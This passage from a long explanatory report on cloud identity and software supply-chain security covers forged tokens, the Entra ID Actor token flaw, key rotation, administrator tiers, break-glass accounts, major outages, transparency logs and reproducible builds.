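The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day they saw several alerts from Big Yellow Taxi, a rule they had written, and contacted Microsoft. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and recognized the forged tokens on 26 June. The Board dates the cancellation of the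 key to 24 June, which doesn't fit that sequence, but the forged tokens had apparently stopped working by 27 June.

### The Actor token flaw, July 2025

An attacker doesn't need to steal a key if a service skips the tenant check. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a gap of this kind in Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory. As he explains in *One Token to rule them all*, Microsoft's own services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to contact one another on a user's behalf. The email service, for example, obtained a signed Actor token and put it inside a second, unsigned token that named the user. One Actor token worked for any user in the tenant for 24 hours.

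The fault was in an old API that programs used to read and change a tenant's users and settings. The API accepted the signature on the Actor token but did not properly check that the token came from the tenant named in the request. Mollema could therefore obtain an Actor token in his own test tenant and use it to act as a Global Administrator in another. He concluded that an attacker could have used the flaw to compromise nearly every Entra ID tenant, although he tested it only in tenants he was allowed to use.

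Customers could not have protected themselves, because Actor tokens bypassed customers' sign-in rules. Microsoft's systems kept no record of issuing the tokens, and the old API did not log requests, so an intruder could have read a tenant's user list and settings without leaving a record. Changes usually left a record, but they would have appeared to come from a real administrator.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. In August, Microsoft stopped customers' applications from obtaining Actor tokens for that API. It rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 in *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025). According to Practical 365, Microsoft had also argued for a score of around 9, because an attacker needed the internal number of a user in the target tenant. Mollema thought an attacker could guess that number within hours at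 most.

Microsoft said it had detected no abuse. Practical 365 asked how the company could know, given that it did not log the use of these tokens. Microsoft may have internal records, but outsiders can't check them.

National clouds, which are separate partitions, were probably safe from an attack that began in the main public cloud. Mollema reasoned that an Actor token from outside would have failed the signature check because national clouds sign tokens with their own keys. He could not test this because he had no access to a national cloud. He also thought the attack would probably have worked between two tenants of the same national cloud.

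### Protecting and replacing keys

On 15 September 2026, NIST and CISA published the final version of the guidance that Galluzzo and Regenscheid had drafted. It is meant for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, and is voluntary unless a policy or contract makes it binding.

For all but the least sensitive systems, the agencies want signing keys kept in hardware-backed or otherwise isolated storage, never permanently on the servers that use them. The strictest form is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs tokens internally. An intruder on the server might be able to make the module sign forged tokens but could not copy the key, so the forging would stop once staff removed the intruder. Storm-0558, by contrast, had the key itself and could forge tokens on its own machines.

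The draft NIST and CISA guidance on token security required hardware security modules for the most sensitive systems. The final version also accepts remote signing services and protected areas inside ordinary processors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. Galluzzo and Regenscheid had noted that protected areas can be faster or cheaper than dedicated hardware, but give attackers more to target.

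Regularly replacing signing keys, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen key is useful. The provider publishes the new public key in advance, lets services accept both keys for a while, and then withdraws the old one. If it withdraws the old key too early, or some services have not yet fetched the new one, people with valid tokens can't get in. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend automating the process to reduce human error. Automation can also go wrong, so rotation needs to be staged and reversible, like any other change.

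The final guidance recommends using a signing key for at most 90 days in the most sensitive systems and for less than a year elsewhere. With a 90-day limit, someone who stole a key at a random moment could use it for 45 days on average, plus the overlap. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for about six weeks, so rotation might not have stopped it if it had stolen a new key, but rotation would have prevented it from using a key from 2016.

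The draft's time limits depended on reach. It allowed 30 days for a key that a provider used for many customers, three months for a key that covered one customer, and a year for a system on an organization's own premises. The final limits depend instead on how sensitive the system is. A key that covers thousands of moderately sensitive customers could now stay in use for most of a year. This seems a step backwards, since a shared key is the most valuable kind to steal.

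### Keys that open less

Mascellino reports that the final guidance also calls for giving each key the narrowest sensible scope. For instance, a key that is valid outside the government's authorized cloud must not sign tokens inside it. Services must also reject any token that doesn't name its audience. Under these rules, the email service would have refused Storm-0558's tokens even though their signatures were mathematically correct.

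A provider could go further and give each tenant its own key, so that a thief who copied one would reach only one tenant, as in the thefts of 2020. But a provider with a million tenants that replaced every key every 90 days would replace about 11,000 keys a day. If one replacement in 100,000 went wrong, a tenant would lose access about every nine days, whereas a mistake with a shared key could lock out every tenant at once. Separate keys help little if the provider stores them all in one place and an intruder breaks into it.

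AWS checks requests from customers' programs with keys that each work for only one date, region and service. A program and AWS share a long-term secret. The program uses the secret to calculate a key for the date, uses that key to calculate one for the region, and uses the region's key to calculate one for the service. Each step uses a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The program signs its requests with the final key, and the service can check them with the same key without having the secret. Someone who stole that key from a database service in Ireland could forge that customer's requests to that service in that region until the date changed, but could not work out the secret or the next day's key.

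This method has three drawbacks. Signing and checking use the same key, so whoever captures the checking service can also forge requests to it, which they couldn't do if the service held only a public key. The service also needs new keys every day, so it eventually stops working without the system that supplies them. And a thief who copies the long-term secret from the customer's program can still do everything the program is allowed to do, everywhere and on any day. NIST and CISA mostly leave such shared-key systems out of their guidance. The draft generally advises against them for tokens because the keys are harder to manage, but acknowledges that using a separate key for each pair of systems limits the damage from a theft.

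### Stolen tokens and forged tokens

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works. NIST and CISA recommend at most an hour, while an Actor token lasted 24 hours and nobody could revoke it sooner. Short lifetimes do not stop an attacker with a signing key, who can sign a new token every hour.

Binding a token to a device works in a similar way. The identity provider writes the fingerprint of a key on the user's laptop into the token, and the service asks the laptop to prove that it has that key, so a copied token is useless on another machine. But a forger with the signing key can write in the fingerprint of a key on their own device. To stop that, the service would have to check the device against a list of the company's registered devices that the forger can't edit. Such lists need upkeep, because a doctor with a replacement phone can't read her email until someone registers the phone.

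A service could instead check every session with the identity provider, a method Galluzzo and Regenscheid call stateful management. This makes it easy to cancel a session and should also expose a forged one, since the provider would have no record of it. However, every service then depends constantly on the identity provider, and an outage there would stop people who are already at work. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that engineers have considered the method impractical for very large systems and that it usually can't connect separate organizations. Most cloud services therefore use signed tokens, some of which can't be cancelled across the whole system.

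Comparing logs is a cheaper way to find forged tokens. If the identity provider records the identifier of every token it issues, and services record the identifier of every token they accept, a token that appears only in the services' records is probably a forgery. The records should leave out the tokens themselves, which NIST and CISA say must never be logged, because anyone who could read the log might reuse them. Storing and comparing billions of entries costs money, and missing entries would cause false alarms. The State Department's Big Yellow Taxi alert had also raised false alarms, but it worked because staff investigated anyway.

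Customers need access to logs so that they can investigate an intrusion themselves. The State Department could examine its own mailbox records, and the Board recommended that cloud providers supply such records by default, without extra charge. Logs also have to be kept long enough to show when an intrusion began. Microsoft published 15 May as the start of Storm-0558's access, based on records it normally kept for 30 days, but the Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier.

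### When an intruder controls the identity provider

An intruder who captures the identity provider can have it issue and sign tokens without copying its key. These tokens pass every check in the table because they are signed with the right key for the right tenant. Storing keys in hardware or limiting each key's scope doesn't help, and the tokens may look like any others in the logs.

What an attacker can reach depends on the level of access they capture. Someone with a hospital's Global Administrator account can reset passwords, appoint new administrators and sign in to any service that accepts the hospital's logins. They may also be able to register their own outside identity provider, whose tokens the hospital's tenant would then accept. Changing the administrator's password would not remove that provider, so staff would also have to review every trusted issuer.

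An intruder at the vendor's level could do the same to every tenant in the partition. A government could also order the vendor to issue a token for one person's mailbox. The customer might notice an unfamiliar login if the vendor logged it and the order allowed the customer to see the record.

An attacker with a stolen signing key or a captured identity provider still can't reach services that keep their own passwords, or data encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. But when services have separate passwords, employees reuse them, and when someone leaves, the company has to close each account individually. A company could keep separate logins for only a few systems, such as its backups, and check those accounts by hand on the day an administrator leaves.

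## Can administrators keep intruders off their own systems and still get in during an emergency?

Engineers use several safeguards to make it harder for an intruder to turn an ordinary break-in into control of a powerful login, such as a hospital's Global Administrator account. One is to isolate the management plane, which is the set of accounts, networks and machines from which administrators run a system. Isolation makes a stolen password much less useful, but it can also shut out the administrators when something breaks, as happened to Facebook in 2021. Organizations therefore keep emergency accounts that bypass many of the safeguards, which also makes those accounts attractive targets for intruders.

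### How to separate administrators' work

Suppose the hospital has 5,000 laptops and ten people who run its identity provider. One of the ten reads her email on the laptop she uses to manage accounts. If she opens a malicious attachment, the attacker's program can copy her administrator login token.

A hospital can start by giving an administrator a separate account for administration, with no mailbox. Phishing emails then reach only her ordinary account. But if she uses both accounts on one laptop, malware that controls the laptop can still capture both.

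A system of tiers closes this gap by barring powerful accounts from signing in to less trusted machines. When a nurse's laptop needs repair, the administrator leaves it to a colleague whose account works only on laptops. An intruder on the nurse's laptop could then steal the colleague's login, which might open thousands of other laptops but not the identity provider.

She also needs a trustworthy computer. A privileged access workstation is a computer used only for administration, with few programs and no email or ordinary web browsing. The hospital can set its identity provider to block her administrator account on any other machine.

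Finally, the hospital can grant her administrator powers only when she has a task that needs them. She requests them, sometimes with a colleague's approval, and they expire after a few hours. If all ten people held their powers permanently, a thief would have 1,680 account-hours a week to exploit. If each person activated them three times a week for two hours each time, the total would fall to 60, about 96% less. Temporary powers help less against an intruder who already controls her session and can wait until she activates them.

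Microsoft recommends using all of these measures together, because attackers go around a single strong control. The measures require a second computer for each administrator and slow administrators down, since even a two-minute change requires the right machine and a fresh activation.

### Microsoft's access model

Microsoft first used tiers to protect on-premises Windows networks. Its *Design an enterprise access architecture* extends the idea to cloud services, outside partners and AI agents. It uses "control plane" to mean the systems that decide who gets access to what, which is narrower than how cloud engineers use the term.

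| Part of the model | What belongs to it | Hospital example | Old tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Identity systems and central access rules | Identity provider | 0 |
| Management plane | Tools that deploy, configure and run other systems | Device management console | 1 |
| Data and workload plane | Applications and data | Patient records | 1 |
| General access | Ordinary users and programs | A nurse's laptop | 2 |

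The main rule in Microsoft's *Enterprise access model*, that nobody should be able to control a higher plane from a lower one, is easy to break by accident. Microsoft's instructions for setting this up use its own identity, security and device management products, including Intune. If the hospital manages its privileged workstations through the same Intune console as its nurses' laptops, someone who captures Intune controls the workstations too. The hospital therefore has to guard the part of Intune that controls those workstations as strictly as the identity provider.

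Programs also hold administrators' powers, but unlike people, they can't be required to log in from a special laptop. Inside its own company, Microsoft instead accepts a program's login only from certain network locations. It had applied this restriction to 4.4 million program identities by April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

None of these layers protects the hospital from someone who has captured the vendor's own control plane, because the vendor's software enforces them.

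### A separate network

In 2024 several governments found that hackers linked to China, often called Salt Typhoon, had broken into major telephone and internet companies around the world. On 3 December, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* to advise the engineers who run such networks. The agencies had seen the hackers exploit existing weaknesses but use no new techniques.

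A router normally receives its instructions over the same network that carries customers' traffic, so an intruder on that network may be able to send it instructions too. The agencies recommend an out-of-band management network, a physically separate network that carries only administrators' commands. Routers should refuse commands from anywhere else, and administrators should connect from dedicated workstations. The separate network also lets engineers reach a router when an accident takes the main network down.

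An intruder in the management network would have a path to every router, so the agencies say the network should not let one router manage another. They also advise companies to store router settings centrally and send them out, instead of trusting each router's own copy. This makes tampering with one router easier to find and reverse, but anyone who captured the central store could change the settings on every router.

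CISA and its partners also want the server that checks administrators' logins to have no link to the company's main identity system. This goes further than Microsoft's model, which relies on one well-protected identity system for everyone. With separate systems, an intruder who captures the identity system used for the company's email gains no power over the routers. But the company has to maintain two lists of users and remove departing users from both.

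The agencies say that out-of-band management can counter many of the intruders' methods when a company builds it properly, but they give no figures for how often it has done so.

### Microsoft's figures about itself

Microsoft has published more numbers than most companies through the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme it started in late 2023. Microsoft produced all of these numbers itself and published no outside auditor's results with them.

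| Report | Sign-in methods that resist phishing | Isolation of credentials between tenants and other environments |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 92% of employee productivity accounts | About 94% |
| November 2025 | 99.6% of employees and devices | About 98% |
| July 2026 | 99.97% of pairs of user and device | 98.7% |

The middle column shows progress, but Microsoft counted something different each time, so the three figures don't form a single series. The isolation figures measure how far Microsoft has removed passwords and keys that would let an intruder move from one environment to another.

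By September 2024, Microsoft had deployed more than 15,000 locked-down devices for work on its live systems (*SFI September 2024 progress report*, 2024). By November 2025, it said that all access to those systems required a locked-down device and that a programme to reduce its applications' powers was 78% complete. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) reports that three objectives of its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) had reached their target and three more were close.

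These figures measure how widely Microsoft has installed its safeguards, not how many intrusions the safeguards stopped or how far its own testers got when they tried to break in. Practical 365 welcomed the cuts in privileged accounts because attackers can't break into accounts that no longer exist.

The last fraction of a percent may matter most. If 99.97% of a company's 400,000 user-device pairs have strong protection, about 120 do not, and an attacker needs only one. The Russian group Midnight Blizzard reached Microsoft's corporate email through an old test account that had no second sign-in step, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. Microsoft has since deleted unused tenants, 6.3 million of them by April 2025, which probably does more to prevent that kind of entry than protecting another tenth of a percent of current employees.

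### Administrators locked out: Facebook and Rogers

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the network that connects its data centres, but the command disconnected them. A bug stopped an audit tool from blocking the command, according to Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started*. Facebook's DNS servers then became unreachable from the rest of the internet, and all of its services went down.

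The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools that Facebook's engineers normally use to investigate an outage. Facebook's out-of-band network was down as well, so the company sent people to the data centres. Facebook (2021) explained that the buildings are hard to enter and that the equipment inside is hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could work on the servers. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* quotes an NBC report in which an unnamed source said that employees without tools were standing around.

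Facebook's safeguards against intruders delayed its own staff. They would also have delayed an intruder who tried to walk into a data centre, but an intruder with an engineer's access could have sent the command that caused the outage without entering one. In Communications of the ACM, the security expert Johnny Young called it alarming that an audit tool could be a single point of failure.

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, had a longer outage that began on 8 July 2022. During the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, staff removed a filter from some of its routers, according to MobileSyrup (2024). Routing data flooded the network core, and the core routers crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, including the operators of electronic payment systems. The outage lasted just over 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks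 for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the Canadian regulator commissioned.

According to BIV, the repair took so long because Rogers' operations centre and other critical sites had no backup connection from another provider. When the network failed, engineers lost much of their access to the equipment they needed to repair, and staff had to travel to remote sites. A backup would have meant buying service from a competitor, which is cheap compared with a day without phones for 12 million people. In July 2024 the regulator, the CRTC (2024), told Rogers that its changes had addressed the cause of the outage.

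A separate management network helps in an emergency only if it stays up when the main one fails. Facebook's separate network went down on the same day as its main network, and Rogers relied on its own network to repair that network. Cloudflare did something similar in 2025.

### Break-glass accounts

Administrators use a break-glass account, named after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass, when normal access fails. This can happen if a mobile network outage blocks the codes they need to sign in, or if the only remaining Global Administrator leaves the company.

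Time-limited powers can also cause a lockout. Suppose nobody holds administrator powers permanently, every activation needs approval, and the hospital forgot to name approvers. By default, Microsoft then lets administrators whose powers are active approve requests. If none are active, nobody can approve anything.

Microsoft therefore tells customers to create emergency accounts before they tighten the login rules, and gives detailed advice on them:

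- **Number:** at least two, so that losing one doesn't matter.
- **Powers:** permanent Global Administrator rights, with no activation step.
- **Login:** a physical security key or a certificate, different from what administrators use every day, and no dependence on an outside identity provider.
- **Storage:** fireproof safes in separate places, with new combinations when someone who knows them leaves.
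- **Exemption:** no login rule that could block the account, such as a requirement for an approved device.
- **Alarms:** a message to other administrators at every sign-in, followed by a review.
- **Tests:** a drill at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes.

Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends exempting at least one account from multifactor authentication and storing its password so that it takes several people to retrieve it. Microsoft's newer advice drops the exemption because a security key meets the requirement without a phone or a mobile network. The newer advice seems better, since a password can leak even if no one opens the place where it is stored.

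CISA and its partners recommend that telecommunications companies use a router's local accounts, which exist on the device itself, only in emergencies. They also recommend changing the password after each use and checking that someone authorized that use.

These accounts are what the other layers are meant to eliminate. After the Stryker attack, McMurry advised that nobody should hold Global Administrator rights permanently, but a break-glass account does, and it is exempt from rules that might stop a thief. The hardware key and the safe make up for much of this, because a remote attacker can't phish a key that nobody uses.

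The exemption has a weakness that is easier to exploit remotely. Microsoft suggests putting the emergency accounts in a security group and exempting that group from the login rules. Anyone who can add members to the group can also exempt a stolen account, so the hospital should restrict who can change it and set an alert for new members.

Alarms are also delayed. If the system checks its sign-in records every five minutes, an intruder could have almost five minutes before it sends an alert. That is enough time to erase about 2,200 devices at the average rate reported for the Stryker attack, about 440 a minute.

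### Cloudflare's backup routes

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own Zero Trust login products, so an outage of its network can also block the staff who have to repair it. In both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare said, security systems kept employees from tools they needed, and some internal systems they depended on were also down. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools.

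By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services. Automated checks keep these backups working, but the company also wanted engineers to practise using them before they had to under pressure, so it held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April.

Such a large group isn't needed just to ensure that someone answers. If five people hold emergency access and each is unreachable 20% of the time, independently, the chance that nobody answers is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But whoever answers may know nothing about the service that failed, since a handful of people can't be expert in all 18 services.

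Giving more people emergency access also gives attackers more accounts to steal. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance in a given year of taking over any one person's emergency access. The chance of taking over at least one person's access is about 0.5% with five people and about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) with 200. Cloudflare did not say how many of the people in the drill hold emergency rights permanently, or whether each person's rights cover all 18 services. If it divided 200 people evenly among the services, each service would have about 11 responders, and an attacker who took over one person's access would reach one service instead of 18.

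### Should emergency access be easy or hard?

The case for easy emergency access is based on past outages. Rogers' customers could not make calls for most of a day, and the time its engineers spent travelling prolonged the outage. Such accidents also seem to be more common than thefts of emergency accounts, although companies might not disclose those thefts.

Responders may also need an emergency route during an attack, because an intruder with Global Administrator rights can remove the other administrators. An emergency account might let the hospital back in, but the intruder can delete that too if they find it first. Emergency accounts inside the tenant are therefore a good remedy for accidents but unreliable after a capture. To recover from a full capture, the hospital needs a route outside the tenant, such as having the vendor verify the hospital's identity and restore control, though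 an impostor could try to use that procedure too.

The case for making emergency access difficult is that an intruder could cause an outage, wait for staff to fetch the key from the safe, and take over the session from a machine the intruder already controls. Microsoft's requirement to use emergency accounts only from a secure workstation guards against this, but people in a hurry are likely to use the nearest laptop. Staff also expect unusual logins and commands during an outage, so they may ignore an alarm they would notice on a normal day.

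How much delay an organization should accept depends on what the emergency route lets someone do. Fetching a key from a safe might delay the hospital by half an hour, and a remote attacker would need an accomplice to get the key. That delay seems acceptable for an account that can erase every device, but it would be too long for reading error logs, which engineers need in the first minutes of almost any outage.

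Organizations can let many people quickly read logs and restart the services they run during an emergency, while keeping Global Administrator rights behind a physical key in a safe. Requiring two people to open the safe would also stop a single dishonest employee, but they might not be able to reach each other if the outage cuts off their phones.

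## Can outsiders check what a captured release channel sends them?

An intruder who gets into a software vendor's release system, through a stolen login or an emergency account, can send customers a malicious update with the vendor's genuine signature. Machines that check only the signature will install it. Outsiders can also check a public log to confirm that everyone got the same file, and rebuild the software independently to confirm that the file matches its published source code. Both methods work, but most machines use neither before installing an update, and neither shows whether the source code is safe.

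### What a signature leaves out

Suppose someone wants to spy on a newspaper that is one of a vendor's million customers. An intruder in the vendor's release system could build a special version of the software, sign it with the vendor's key and send it only to the newspaper. The other customers would get the ordinary version and notice nothing, and the newspaper would have no other copy to compare with its own.

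Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* describes a signature as a certificate of origin, which doesn't show that the vendor meant to release the file. A file signed with a stolen key or by a dishonest employee can have a valid signature, and so can a leaked test version.

Customers in the 2020 SolarWinds attack could not have found the problem by comparing copies of the bad update, because everyone who installed it received the same one. The intruders had swapped in their own code while the company's build server was compiling the source, and SolarWinds then signed the result. Comparing the update with the source code would have exposed the swap, but only SolarWinds' staff had the source.

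### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list of releases. The operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. If customers' machines accept only files on the list, the intruder also has to list the special version meant for the newspaper, and the vendor's staff might notice an entry they didn't make.

Logs use a Merkle tree so that a machine can check one entry without downloading the rest of the list, which may be very long. The tree is built from hashes, which are numbers calculated from files. A hash works as a fingerprint because any change to a file gives a different number. The log combines each pair of hashes into a new hash, then combines pairs of those, until a single hash remains, called the root.

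Suppose a log has eight releases. To combine two numbers, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. The first two hashes, 12 and 45, give 36 + 315 = 351, which becomes 51.

| Level | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Eight releases | 12, 45, 31, 60, 27, 88, 54, 19 |
| Four pairs | 51, 13, 97, 95 |
| Two halves | 44, 56 |
| Root | 24 |

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, which makes a checkpoint. A customer who has downloaded the third release calculates its hash, 31, and gets three other hashes from the log: 60, 51 and 56. Her machine then works up the tree:

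1. 31 and 60 give 13.
2. 51 and 13 give 44.
3. 44 and 56 give 24, which matches the root.

The three hashes are an inclusion proof. A tampered file with the hash 32 would have produced a root hash of 87. Each step halves the part of the log still in question, so a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. Real hashes have up to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

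A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the log had four entries and a root of 44 when the customer's machine last checked. The log now supplies 56, and the machine combines 44 with 56 to get the new root, 24. This shows that the first four entries are unchanged.

The assurance that nobody can hide malicious entries in one of Google's logs for Android apps comes from outsiders who keep old checkpoints and compare them with new ones. Google presents the log's entry 39, a test entry it published by mistake, as proof that nobody can, but that entry shows only that Google left it in place.

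### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing the newspaper one that includes the special version and everybody else one that omits it. Each log would pass the checks above. This is known as a split view.

Witnesses are independent organizations that also sign a log's checkpoints. Valsorda explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that a witness stores only the latest checkpoint it has seen, and signs a new one only after a consistency proof connects the two. A checkpoint from the second log would fail that test. The witness would then have two operator-signed checkpoints that can't belong to one log, and it could publish them as evidence. Customers' machines reject checkpoints that too few witnesses have signed.

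The number of signatures needed depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are ten witnesses and customers require three signatures, an operator could show one log to three witnesses and a different log to three others, and all six would sign in good faith. Valsorda says the people who inspect the log would therefore need to see at least eight signatures. Because 3 + 8 = 11 and there are only ten witnesses, at least one must have signed for both groups.

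If everyone requires *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, any two sets of signers share at least 2*k* − *n* members. A split view is impossible if this minimum overlap is larger than the number of dishonest witnesses. With ten witnesses, two of them possibly dishonest, *k* has to be at least 7, but then the vendor can't release anything while four or more witnesses are offline.

Valsorda's demonstration service, a directory of encryption keys, requires signatures from two of its three witnesses. His company, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. It could therefore create a split view on its own by signing two versions of the log and showing a different one to each of the other witnesses. That hardly matters in a demonstration, but a vendor worried about capture should choose witnesses it doesn't control.

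Independent witnesses are still scarce. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built devices held by trusted custodians, but they all depend on the reputation of one Google team, TrustFabric. According to an April 2026 copy of transparency.dev's site, the team was still preparing a production version of another witness service.

Even honest witnesses check only that the list is consistent. Monitors have to read the entries and look for illegitimate ones. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often do only some of these checks and believe they have checked everything.

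A log with witnesses and monitors can withstand a very powerful attacker. CHAINS, a research project at the Swedish university KTH, describes Sigsum, a system designed for an attacker who controls the signing key, the distribution system, the log and a few of the witnesses. The attacker can still release a malicious file, but machines that require signatures to be logged will accept it only if its signature is public.

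### What deployed systems check

| System | Contents of the log | What a customer's machine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Website certificates | Browsers check for promises from at least two logs; most DNS programs check nothing |
| Go checksum database | Hashes of Go software packages | An inclusion proof for every package |
| Sigstore | Signatures on software | The signer's identity and the log entry, if the user runs the check |
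| Pixel phones | System images | Google's signature; owners can check the log by hand |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Server software | Proof that the server is running listed software |

The Go programming language's checksum database gives the best protection against a captured download server. Go's standard tool checks this log automatically whenever it downloads a package, so package authors don't have to manage keys. But an inclusion proof shows only that a version is in the log, not that it is the latest, so a captured server could hide a security fix by offering only older versions.

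A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real website. Browsers accept certificates from many certificate authorities, and Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs, was a response to a 2011 break-in at one of them, DigiNotar. A browser doesn't normally request an inclusion proof from a log, because the request would reveal which site the user is visiting. Instead, it accepts signed promises to list the certificate. According to agwa.name (2018), Chrome left the checking of logs to Google's servers, so its users had to trust Google to do it honestly.

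Sigstore lets developers sign software by logging in instead of guarding a key for years. Anyone checking a file must specify whose signature they expect and which login service should have confirmed the signer's identity. An intruder who captured that login service could sign as the developer, and probably only the developer would recognize the false entry in the public log. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announced a new version of the log, said witnesses would be added "soon".

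Pixel phones accept a system image based on Google's signature, without checking the log. To check the log, the owner connects the phone to a computer, installs developer tools and types several commands. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) says most owners will never need to do this. The basic method in Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* reads the image's fingerprint from the running phone, so a malicious system could supply a copied one. Google offers a fuller procedure for people who want more certainty.

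If few owners check, the log protects the public better than it protects a chosen victim. Suppose one owner in 10,000 checks properly. If an intruder with Google's signing key sent a million phones an image that wasn't in the log, about 100 owners would find it. If the intruder sent it to 50 phones, the chance that anyone would find it would be about 0.5%.

Since 1 May 2026, Google has also listed its own production Android apps. Each entry contains a file's hash, package name and version number. A single version of an app can have many files. On Google's example phone, one version of the system app Play Services has 11, and the number varies by device. An intruder who controlled both the signing key and the log, or a government that compelled Google, might be able to list a special version under an ordinary-looking version number. Monitors would see the file's hash but would not have the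 file itself, and they might not recognize the entry as unusual.

Apple publishes both the software and its hashes for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests too large for a phone. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software and signs the result, a process called attestation. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that phones will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. So an intruder who installed an unlisted version would receive no data unless they could also forge the attestation. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download each release, check the log and run the software on their own machines.

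Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud in 2026, with NVIDIA processors, and Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reported that the security model had not changed. A commentator in flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objected that outsiders can't rebuild the software, so they can't confirm that the servers run the published source. This is a real gap, though researchers can still study the compiled programs, which takes longer than reading source code.

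### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Certificates also show how long a wrongly issued item can sit in a public log before anyone notices. Cloudflare runs a DNS service at 1.1.1.1, and programs that connect to it securely check a certificate for that address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve such certificates without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its systems.

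Someone who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept a machine's traffic, could have impersonated Cloudflare's service to that machine if it trusted Fina. Microsoft included Fina in its list of trusted authorities, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse.

Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and cancelled it 33 minutes later. The first public report that Cloudflare lists came on 1 September 2025, 561 days after Fina issued that certificate. Fina had cancelled most of the others by then, some within minutes and some after several weeks, but three were still valid. The oldest of these had been valid for 100 days. Cloudflare mishandled two reports before its staff noticed a third on 3 September. Fina cancelled the last certificates on the morning of 4 September.

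Cloudflare operates certificate logs and runs a service that warns customers about suspicious certificates, but its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses like 1.1.1.1. The system also produced more alerts than staff could review, so the company had not switched it on for all its domains.

Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Fina had listed the certificates in a log, but most DNS programs don't require that, so a thief could have left them out.

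Monitors, like the alerts on emergency bypasses, defend better against spies than against attackers who want to destroy data. If a malicious update erases disks as soon as it arrives, its log entry may appear only seconds before the damage starts.

### Rebuilding a program from its source

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, because the compiler may record the time, the names of folders or the order in which it read the source files. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who repeats it gets the same file, bit for bit. If several organizations rebuild a release and get a file with the same hash as the vendor's, an intruder who altered the release in the vendor's build system would also have had to compromise all of those organizations, or something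 they share, such as the compiler.

Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system, has worked on making its packages reproducible since 2013. The Reproducible Builds project tests this by building each package twice and comparing the results. In October 2025, it counted 36,285 reproducible packages out of 37,679 (96.3%) in the next Debian release on ordinary PC processors. Another 761 compiled but gave different files, and most of the rest failed to compile. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) describes a different service, which tries to reproduce the packages that Debian actually distributes.

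Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked packages that fail the check from entering its testing branch, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. The release team can make exceptions, which Debian (2026) records in a public file. In the autumn of 2026, a single line in that file exempted one version of bpftune, a tool that adjusts Linux settings, on one type of processor. An intruder with the release team's powers could add a similar line for a malicious package, although someone might see it and ask why.

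Other projects use the same method. The Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous use, has several people build each release and compare the results, and volunteers rebuild Arch Linux packages. But customers can't rebuild most commercial software, including the device management and security products described in earlier sections, because its vendors keep the source private.

Build provenance, a record of which source code went into a file and which build system produced it, is easier for such vendors to adopt. SLSA, an industry framework, defines levels of assurance for it. The lowest requires only that the record exists, the next that a hosted build service signs it, and the highest that the service isolates builds so that they can't tamper with one another or forge the record. The customer still has to trust the build service. A record from SolarWinds' compromised server would probably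 have named the correct source code, even though the finished program contained other code.

### The xz backdoor, 2024

In early 2024, someone put a backdoor in two releases of xz, a widely used compression tool, after spending about two years earning the trust of the project's volunteers. Part of the backdoor was hidden in test files in the public source repository. A script that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributors often build from.

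| Check | What it would have found |
|---|---|
| Signature | Nothing, because the attacker was an authorized maintainer |
| Transparency log | Nothing, because everyone received the same archives |
| Rebuild from the archive | Nothing, because the archive contained the script |
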